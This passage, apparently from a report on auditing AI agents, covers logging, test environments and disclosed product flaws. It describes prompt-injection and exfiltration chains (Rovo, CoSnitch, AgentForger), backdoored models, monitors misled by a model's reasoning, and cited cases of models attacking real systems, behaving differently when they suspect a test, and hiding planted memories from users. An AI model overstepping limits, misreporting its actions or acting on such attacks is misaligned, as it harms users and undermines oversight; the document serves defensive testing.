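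They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar rule, 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 had incomplete records. The rejected calls never ran, so they did no damage, but a tester counting how often a model proposes forbidden calls would undercount them. Of the study's 365 unaltered records, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

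Some vendors protect logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the rest. The hash chain passed as valid every time, because it only detects changes made after the harness has written an entry.

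Careful reading didn't help much. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the model that best distinguished altered records from originals detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another model detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, judged by majority vote, detected 37%.

Comparing the record with a second one worked far better. The researchers ran a separate program that logged the model's traffic, the processes started and the files changed. They then used simple rules to find items that appeared in only one of the two records. The rules, which were fixed in advance, caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's copies of all 708 calls also matched the second log exactly, so a buyer could ask for those copies too. These were coding tasks of at most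 seven minutes, so the comparison could be harder for a shop agent that runs all day.

### Recording from the operating system

The operating system can supply such a second record, because programs go through the operating system to start other programs, open files and connect to the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records these events with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's core. It also captures the agent's messages to the model just before encryption. It then links a model's reply to later events by checking which program started which, how soon the events followed the reply, and whether file names or commands in the reply match those in the events.

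In one test, an agent building a software project followed a hidden instruction to read a system file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and gave them to a second model, which identified the attack. One test is not enough to estimate a detection rate. Recording slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average.

AgentSight monitors only the agent and the programs it starts. It would miss a command that the agent schedules to run an hour later, after the agent has exited, because the system's scheduler would start that command. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens the file. In their test, the label linked the scheduled command to the original request. AgentLoupe slowed tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. The researchers haven't measured how often it follows a false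 link or misses a real one.

Some operating-system records are incomplete. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, tested a recorder that periodically checks which programs are running, a method that works on several operating systems. It caught programs lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every 500. If the recorder misses a program and the only similar one in the record belongs to another agent, that agent can be wrongly blamed. The recorder added 62% to 409% to the running time, which isn't comparable with AgentSight's 2.9% because *ExecWeave*'s workloads never waited for a model and the shortest took only a tenth of a second.

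The shop's operating-system records can reveal a tool that secretly opens a file or contacts an outside server. They don't cover the payment company's machines, so the tester still needs that company's records.

### Keeping the evidence

A finding is easier to defend if someone else can repeat the test, so the report should state the exact versions of the agent, system prompt, tools and documents. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response. Both are worth keeping because a provider may use a newer version when a request gives only a general model name. A fixed random seed makes the same output more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The tester should keep the raw record of the original failure and report how many repeat runs failed.

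Timestamps need a common clock, or a refund can appear to come before the request for it. Dai and colleagues also used a public service to timestamp the newest entry in their log, which makes it hard for an operator to backdate the entries. They set their checking rules before some of the runs, so the results of those runs couldn't influence the rules.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a record that also includes hashes of the inputs and outputs, the user's authorization, and each check's result, labeled as coming from fixed code or from a model. The paper cites figures of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for hash-chained logging. A million events would take roughly half a gigabyte, not counting the prompts and documents.

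Those texts are also the main privacy risk. If a trace stores the result of every order lookup, Tom's address is in the trace store too, where engineers who can't open his order may be able to read it. The stolen session records in the Cursor break-in show how useful such a collection can be to an attacker. OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default. For live products that need the content, it recommends storing it separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

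Tests with fictitious customers can record everything, which is a good reason to do most of the testing that way. On the live product, the shop could delete the text on a fixed date and keep document IDs and hashes longer. A hash can later confirm that a saved document is the one the agent read, but it can't restore a document that nobody kept. Plain hashes also give little protection to short values such as phone numbers, because anyone with the log can hash every possible number and look for a match.

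## Test environments and levels of access

To record everything, a tester needs a place to run the agent and someone willing to share the records. The shop's agent could run in four places. The table follows the same test through each. In this test, Maria asks about Tom's order and the model requests the lookup.

| Where the test runs | What happens to the lookup | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
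| Tools simulated by a model | A second model makes up an order | Whether the agent attempts forbidden lookups |
| Coded stand-ins | A small program returns a fake order to any caller | The same, but with repeatable tool results |
| A copy of the real system with synthetic data | The shop's own permission check runs | Whether the check works, if the copy has the live settings |
| The live product with test accounts | The live permission check runs | Whether the check works for real customers |

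Ruan and colleagues' ToolEmu (2024) is an early example of the first approach. It used a language model to simulate the tools, so a tester could describe a bank or a door lock in text instead of building one. Human evaluators judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be valid in the real world. Mou and colleagues object that a simulated tool's answers vary from run to run, which makes results hard to reproduce.

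Coded stand-ins avoid that problem. The tools in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, keep their data in memory and never contact real services or use real credentials. But if a stand-in ignores permissions, the "leak" of Tom's address is an artefact of the test. Stand-ins also lack the real tools' unsafe sinks, and tests that use stand-ins often leave out the real client. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, found substantially more distinct agent failures when simulated users worked through both the API and the user interface than through either alone.

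Testing a copy of the real system can reveal flaws in permissions, retrieval and sinks, because the copy runs the shop's own code. It can also reveal unexpected damage. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, checks whether the agent exposes planted fake credentials, adds users to privileged groups or bypasses a sandbox. Most misleading results from a copy come from its settings and data. If developers gave the copy's service account extra rights, Maria may see Tom's order there but not in the live shop. A retrieval fault that appears only with 50,000 orders may not show up in a copy with 100. Comparing the two systems' settings before the test takes little work and catches many of these differences.

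No test copy matches the live product's settings exactly, but a test that the live product fails can do real harm. A refund to a test account moves real money, and a planted document may turn up in a real customer's search. It therefore makes sense to look for flaws in the copy, then confirm a few of them on the live product with harmless tests.

### How close a simulation can get

OpenAI has measured how well one kind of simulation predicts live behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release.

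Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2. Differences between the test and live environments appear to explain most of that error. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests testers should make the test tools match the live ones before spending much time on more realistic prompts.

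Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools used by coding agents, then asked GPT-5.4 in a separate call to tell real runs from simulated ones. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator also had the original conversation, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A different model might still notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed.

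The test harness can introduce errors too. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) reran Agent Security Bench after changing only Python's hash seed, a number that can affect the order of items in a collection. This changed up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but its attack success rate moved by at most five points because many of the changes cancelled out.

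The seed affected the results by changing the order in which the agent saw its tools. Sorting the tools forwards instead of backwards raised the attack success rate by up to 19 points, because the benchmark's naming convention then put the attacker's tools first. The benchmark also reported a success rate of 0% when the model server had rejected every request. A tester can avoid the first problem by using the live product's tool order, or by averaging over several orders if it varies, and the second by marking failed runs as inconclusive.

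### When the model notices the test

Even an accurate environment can give misleading results if the model recognizes it as a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or any effect on behaviour.

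Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, distinguish between two suspicions that could skew a test's results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may act more recklessly than in real use, so the test overstates the risk. If the model thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the risk.

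Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded whether each model attacked people outside the exercise. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 attempted a full attack in 60% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in none, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

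A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5's reasoning mention that it might be in an alignment test, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

Telling the model about the test in half of the runs measures the effect more directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment. Still, the method is simple enough for the shop's tester to copy. A large difference between the two halves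 would be a good reason not to treat the score as an estimate of live behaviour.

In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it suspected a test and 39% of its other runs. But suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In one run, a model suspected a test, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to carry out a hazardous instruction, and did so.

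Many tests are easy for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or live use, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of live conversations. It relied mainly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The stock jailbreak prompts used in endpoint scans are probably just as easy to spot.

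Testers can remove some of the signs that an environment is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) used a simulated life-support system, and early agents noticed that the equipment readings were zero and the timestamps started at zero. The study then ran the system for 24 simulated hours before each test and gave the sensors realistic names. In 672 later runs, no agent reported being in a simulation, though an agent might have suspected it without saying so. In the shop, an equivalent sign would be twenty orders placed in the same minute by customers called "Test User".

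### When isolation fails

A realistic test is also more dangerous if the agent can escape it. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

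Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later withdrew that explanation as too strong. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although the evidence it had indicated that it was on the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning favoured whatever let it continue the task.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

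A shop agent is much less likely to do anything similar, because the models in these exercises were told to break into computers and had some safeguards turned off. But the same kind of configuration error could let a test agent email real customers. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. For the shop, that means blocking all outgoing traffic except to the callback server, then testing the block before the first run by trying to reach another outside address from the agent's machine.

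Written limits on access help, but they aren't enough. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic replayed part of one incident with Claude Opus 4.7, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a note that forbade access reduced that to zero. But when Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit ban to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was using, the model still continued its attack in 3 of 25 replays.

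The agent also needs a working way to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's system.

Testers should be careful about giving a monitor the agent's reasoning. In the Mythos 5 incident, an Anthropic monitor that reviews runs afterwards flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's talk of a simulation. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. A judge could therefore grade the actions before reading the agent's explanation.

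### What each level of access adds

Testers need only black-box access to run permission tests, make client recordings and use callback servers. With grey-box access, they can also inspect tool calls, retrieved passages and database states. White-box access also lets them inspect the code and the model's internals.

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send queries and read outputs miss too much. With access to a model's internals, auditors can run stronger attacks, study more closely how the model works, and train it further to bring out hidden behaviour. The paper also recommends giving auditors documentation, data and the developer's own test results, which help them choose better tests.

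That argument is about auditing models, and it only partly applies to applications. The shop can share its code, but if it rents its model from another company, it can't share the model's internals. The internals wouldn't help much in finding most of the weaknesses that matter to the shop. For example, a tester can find out whether the refund tool checks the ledger without seeing them.

Internal readouts are more useful for detecting test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that these readouts connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. It objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't tell from the 43% alone which way to adjust the test results.

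Access to saved runs is also valuable. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of an earlier run, then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation. Six of the seven models often continued an attack even though, when asked about the same situation, they said it would harm real people. A scanner that asks an agent what it would do may likewise get a falsely reassuring answer.

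How useful a model's written reasoning is depends on the purpose. Järviniemi and colleagues call it crucial to understanding their incident. But when Williams and colleagues used public conversations to predict rates of misbehaviour, the average error was 2.5-fold with the reasoning and 3.1-fold without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Vendors have reasonable grounds to refuse deeper access. Code and system prompts can be trade secrets, engineers have to spend time preparing the records, and a tester's copy of the logs could be stolen. These problems are often manageable. For the AISI incident, a few researchers from AISI and Anthropic analysed the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted versions. For its own four incidents, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation organization, wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks. A shop could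 offer much less, such as a supervised session on a copy of its system with fake customers.

A vendor may also argue, correctly, that black-box testing shows what an outsider could do, which is a good reason to include some, especially through the real client. But an attacker can spend a year on one product, while a hired tester may have two weeks. Grey-box access makes up for some of that difference because the tester doesn't have to spend the first week guessing which tools exist.

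### How far the scanners have moved

By late 2025, some scanners could do more than send prompts and score replies. Promptfoo could collect an application's OpenTelemetry traces during a test. PyRIT could operate a web page through Playwright and plant text in a document for the target to read. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent could test agents using stand-in tools with synthetic data. garak still mainly sent prompts and scored the output.

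These features can turn an endpoint scan into a limited grey-box test, but only if someone connects them. promptfoo can't check a refund amount if the shop's trace leaves out the tool's arguments, as OpenTelemetry does by default. Microsoft's stand-ins can show that an agent requests data it shouldn't, but not whether the shop's database would refuse the request. Knowing the scanner's name isn't enough, so a buyer should also ask which features the tester turned on and what evidence each verdict was based on.

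For each weakness, the table lists the lowest level of access that is usually enough to produce convincing evidence. Black-box access here can include several ordinary accounts and a callback server.

| Weakness | Minimum access | Instrument | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text in the reply | Black-box | Endpoint scan | Checking a sample of the judge's verdicts |
| Another customer's record in the reply | Black-box | Permission matrix with canaries | Setting up accounts and repeating runs |
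| Data sent out by the client | Black-box | Real client with traffic recording | Maintaining scripts for each client |
| Data sent out by the vendor's servers | Black-box | Callback server | Waiting for late requests and sorting out false alarms |
| A forbidden action behind a refusal | Grey-box | Tool-call log and the affected records | Getting access to the records |
| Forbidden passages that the reply doesn't quote | Grey-box | Canary documents and a retrieval log | Planting a document for each group |
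| Obedience to hidden instructions | Grey-box | Planted text and a log of the model's input | Proving delivery in every run |
| Unwanted changes | Grey-box | State diff | Building the copy and writing the allowed sets |
| Abuse of business rules | Grey-box | Simulated customers and checks on the ledger | The business owner's time to settle the rules |
| Harm over long runs | Grey-box | Persistent accounts and linked records | Many long runs |
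| Unsafe use of model output | White-box (code) | Taint analysis and instrumented sinks | Investigating false alarms |

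## Would a scan have found them? Disclosed vulnerabilities case by case

Public reports of flaws in real products offer a rough check on how much an endpoint scan misses. The cases here are flaws in AI products that became public from 2025 on, with a technical account from the discoverer or the vendor. Three questions apply to each:

1. Could text typed into the chat from one ordinary account have triggered the flaw?
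2. Would the reply have shown it?
3. Which instrument would have shown it?

A case counts as "found" if a scanner with a suitable probe and detector could have flagged the flaw from the replies to typed prompts. It counts as "with changes" if the replies would have contained the evidence only after the tester took an extra step, such as planting a web page, adding an account or following up a reply by hand. The rest count as "not found". These criteria favor scanners, because a clue in the reply is enough even if proving the flaw takes another tool.

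### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an AI agent that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that starts when an employee uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence and adds what it finds to a web address. It then opens the address without asking for approval, and this sends the data to the attacker's server. If the employee reopens the chat, it contains the suggested ticket changes but no sign of the attack.

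The attack worked even when the company had turned off web search for Rovo, because that setting did not disable the tool for opening web pages. Anyone who checked only the setting could have concluded that Rovo could not reach outside sites. A tester with an ordinary account could have discovered this access by putting a canary in a ticket and uploading a file with a callback address.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further in more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its report.

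Another Rovo flaw needed no file. According to Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), one click on a link ran an attacker's instructions in the user's session, without a warning or confirmation request.

### Links that contain a prompt

A chain of three flaws in the personal version of Microsoft Copilot also began with a link. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a link to Copilot could fill in the prompt box, but the user still had to press Enter. Adding a second, undocumented parameter to the link made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. The prompt could then make Copilot search the user's connected Gmail or Google Drive and fetch a web address containing the results. The remaining flaw let hidden text on a web page add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory, while the user received an ordinary summary of the page.

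The researchers learned about the parameter from Copilot's replies. When they asked how to make a prompt run automatically, Copilot said this was impossible. They kept asking why, and in one refusal Copilot named the parameter and said it no longer worked. They tried it and found that it still worked.

Here the evidence was in the transcript, but most scanners would probably have missed it because a detector that looks for compliance counts a refusal as a pass. Someone had to open the link to discover that the refusal was wrong. Detecting the other two flaws required different evidence. A callback server would have recorded the outgoing data, and comparing Copilot's memory before and after the summary would have revealed the planted instruction.

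Varonis reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists it as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Varonis found no evidence of real attacks.

In ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder, a link could create a whole new agent. The builder lets employees make an agent by describing what it should do, and Zenity Labs found that a link could supply and submit that description. The attack, called AgentForger, worked on a logged-in employee who had access to the builder and had already connected a service such as Outlook. After one click, the builder did the following:

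- It gave the new agent access to the employee's connected services.
- It changed the Outlook setting for sensitive actions from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
- It published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
- It started a preview, which ran the agent on the employee's real accounts.

On each run, the agent checked the inbox for new orders from the attacker and emailed back the results.

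A scanner that submitted the same prompt to the builder would presumably have received the same agent and an accurate description of it. It would have had little to flag, because employees are allowed to build agents. The flaw was that a stranger could supply the prompt. Zenity also identifies a second cause, that a prompt could turn off approvals, and a careful reader of the replies might have questioned that. Zenity reported AgentForger on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later.

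Counting SearchLeak, four flaws at three companies let a link supply the prompt. Varonis calls this "Parameter-to-Prompt" injection in an account of SearchLeak reposted by the Cloud Security Alliance. A simple test is to put a harmless prompt in the link, open the link in a logged-in browser and check whether the prompt runs before anyone presses Enter. The tester needs the parameter names, which are far easier for the vendor's engineers to list than for an outsider to guess.

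### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow

Dialogflow CX is a Google service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots. Developers can add blocks of Python code to a chatbot, for example to look something up in another system. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) found that all the chatbots with code blocks in the same customer project shared one environment on Google's servers. Code from any of these chatbots could overwrite the file that ran the code blocks for all of them.

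An attacker with permission to edit one agent could therefore take over the others. The altered file could copy conversations to an outside server, or make a chatbot ask customers to log in again and capture their passwords. The attacker could then restore the original code block, so the console would look normal while the altered file kept running. Google's Cloud Logging didn't record the overwrite.

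No customer message could have triggered this flaw, so adding more prompts to a scan would not have found it. The attack "did not touch the model at all" (The Hacker News, 2026). A scan run after an attack might have received one of the fake login requests, but this would have revealed the break-in rather than the flaw that allowed it.

A tester could extend the permission matrix from customers to employees. They could create two agents, give a test employee the right to edit only one, and have that agent's code leave a harmless marker file. If code in the other agent can read the file, the two share an environment. The same code could also try to contact a callback server. In Varonis' test, the connection succeeded even in a project protected by Google's controls for keeping data from leaving. The researchers worked in their own Google project, so a customer could have run these tests too.

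Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and a full fix in June, and Varonis knew of no real attacks before then.

### Four findings from July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) groups four pieces of research and argues that in each, "the model behaves" and the failure is in what surrounds it. That is right for the flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude act on web pages, but it fits some of the others less well.

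Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. A task loads when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's website. The security firm Manifold found that the extension didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension with access to that website could fake one. The user still had to approve the task in the default mode, but it ran silently in the "Act without asking" mode.

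Manifold got the same result with three different Claude models. No prompt could have revealed the missing check, but a tester could have found it by reading the extension's code or sending a fake click. Manifold reported it on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July, found the check still missing, and reported no patch as of 14 July. The general problem isn't limited to one company. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a September follow-up in which malicious extensions could manipulate agents in several browsers.

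The work on agents' memory is probably *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model to write emails that plant a false memory in a personal assistant. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant saved the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and was influenced by the memory when answering in a later session. Across 56 test cases, 87.5% of attacks succeeded on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Claude's agent software with Sonnet 4.6. Five kinds of handwritten attack, which told the assistant to save the memory silently, never succeeded on either model, so a tester who tried only those would have missed the vulnerability.

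Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the user's request that asked the assistant to report what it had checked and done. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its replies hid the attack in only 7.1%. The added sentence worked less well with Sonnet 4.5, whose replies hid the attack in a quarter of cases. A scanner could easily add the sentence, provided the tester had also planted the email. Comparing the memory before and after the run can reveal the false memory even when the reply hides the attack. It may also be safer than having a model read the full record, since a monitoring model that did so missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw.

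The other two July findings don't fit the selection rule, because neither is a flaw that someone reported in a product. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security firm Semgrep poisoned an open-weight model themselves to see how hard it was. According to The Next Web, it took about an hour, less than £75 and ten tainted training examples to make the model write code with a hidden security hole. The fault in this case is in the model itself, so it's hard to say that the model behaves correctly.

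A scan can catch a poisoned model only if one of its prompts triggers the malicious behavior. For AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher altered five open-weight models so that they inserted a malicious payload when asked to change the Linux kernel. They did so every time, and behaved normally on every other task tested. However many other prompts it sent, a scan would have needed a kernel request to trigger the payload and a detector for malicious code to recognize it. A tester with access to the model's weights may not have to guess the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research toward a scanner for such models.

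PromptArmor's July study tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. In six weeks, 931 of them changed. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. A test of an assistant with the old Dropbox connector couldn't have covered those four tools. The tester should therefore save the list of tools with the test results and compare it with the current list before anyone relies on the results.

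### The cases side by side

Some flaws do appear in replies, and a suitable probe could have found the one in Lenovo's chatbot. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* reports that ChatGPT's summary of a malicious web page could contain the attacker's link or image. Finding this flaw would have taken slightly more work, because a tester would have had to publish such a page first. An ordinary detector for outside links could then have flagged the reply.

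In the table, cases with similar answers share a row.

| Case | Could typed text trigger it? | Would the reply show it? | What would have shown it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo's chatbot | Yes | Yes, an HTML tag | A markup probe, then a check of the staff's page | Found |
| ChatGPhish | No, it needs a web page | Yes, the attacker's link or image | A planted page | With changes |
| Copilot and confidential emails | Yes, if the mailbox has a labelled draft | Yes, the email's contents | A labelled canary in each folder | With changes |
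| Asana | Unclear | Probably, another company's data | Two test companies with canaries | With changes |
| EchoLeak, CamoLeak, ForcedLeak | No, they need planted text | The image links, but not the leak | The real client with traffic recording | With changes |
| CoSnitch | Yes | Only the name of the link parameter | A callback server and a comparison of the memory | With changes |
| False memory by email | No, it needs a planted email | Usually, if the tester asks what the agent did | A comparison of the memory | With changes |
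| SearchLeak | Partly, because the link was part of the flaw | An image tag that looks harmless | The real client with traffic recording | Not found |
| ShadowLeak, SalesBleed, ReLeak | No, they need planted text | Not reliably | A callback server | Not found |
| Rovo, uploaded file | No, it needs a file | No | A callback server | Not found |
| AgentForger, RovoBlast | Only as the user's own request | No | A test link in a logged-in browser | Not found |
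| Claude for Chrome | No | No | Code review or a fake click | Not found |
| Dialogflow | No | No | Two agents and a marker file | Not found |
| McHire, ServiceNow | No | No | Tests of the login and the API | Not found |

An unmodified scan could have found one of the 20 cases, and a modified scan could have found eight more. Both would have missed the other eleven. Another tester might grade a few cases differently. SearchLeak is a close call, because a strict detector could have flagged the image tag. Asana's grade is mostly a guess, since the company didn't explain the coding error.

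In nine of the cases, a callback server or a recording of the client's traffic would have captured the data leaving. Both methods work with an ordinary account, so they are a reasonable first addition to a buyer's endpoint scan.

### Why one in twenty isn't a detection rate

The cases are a small selection from those that fit the rule, and published flaws are themselves an unusual sample, so 5% is not a reliable estimate of the share of flaws that scans find.

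Most of these reports come from people searching by hand for flaws that ordinary tools miss. When a company's own scanner finds a flaw before release, an engineer usually fixes it and nobody writes a report. Suppose a group of products has 1,000 flaws, and scans can find 600 of them. The companies quietly fix 590 of those, and the other 10 become public. Manual researchers publish 100 of the remaining 400. Scans could then have found only 10 of the 110 published flaws, or 9%, even though they can find 60% of all the flaws. These numbers are invented, but the real gap could be as large.

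The sample also reflects the interests of a few people. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a long series of flaws in different AI products. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that all of those attacks began by exposing a model to untrusted content. A researcher who studied refund limits or shared folders would have produced a very different list.

Many of the reports also come from firms that sell AI security, which have a commercial reason to publish flaws that a customer's existing tools can't detect. Varonis describes CoSnitch as producing "zero anomalous signals" and ends its report by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. The flaws are real, and vendors have fixed most of them. But the claim that nobody could have noticed is less certain, because Microsoft ran the servers that sent the data out and may have had records that Varonis couldn't see.

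The table is therefore better evidence of which kinds of flaw a scan can miss than of how often it misses them. To estimate a miss rate, someone would have to scan products with known flaws, as Doupé and colleagues did for web scanners. A company could do something similar with flaws it has fixed, including those it never announced, by restoring the old versions in a test environment and scanning them.
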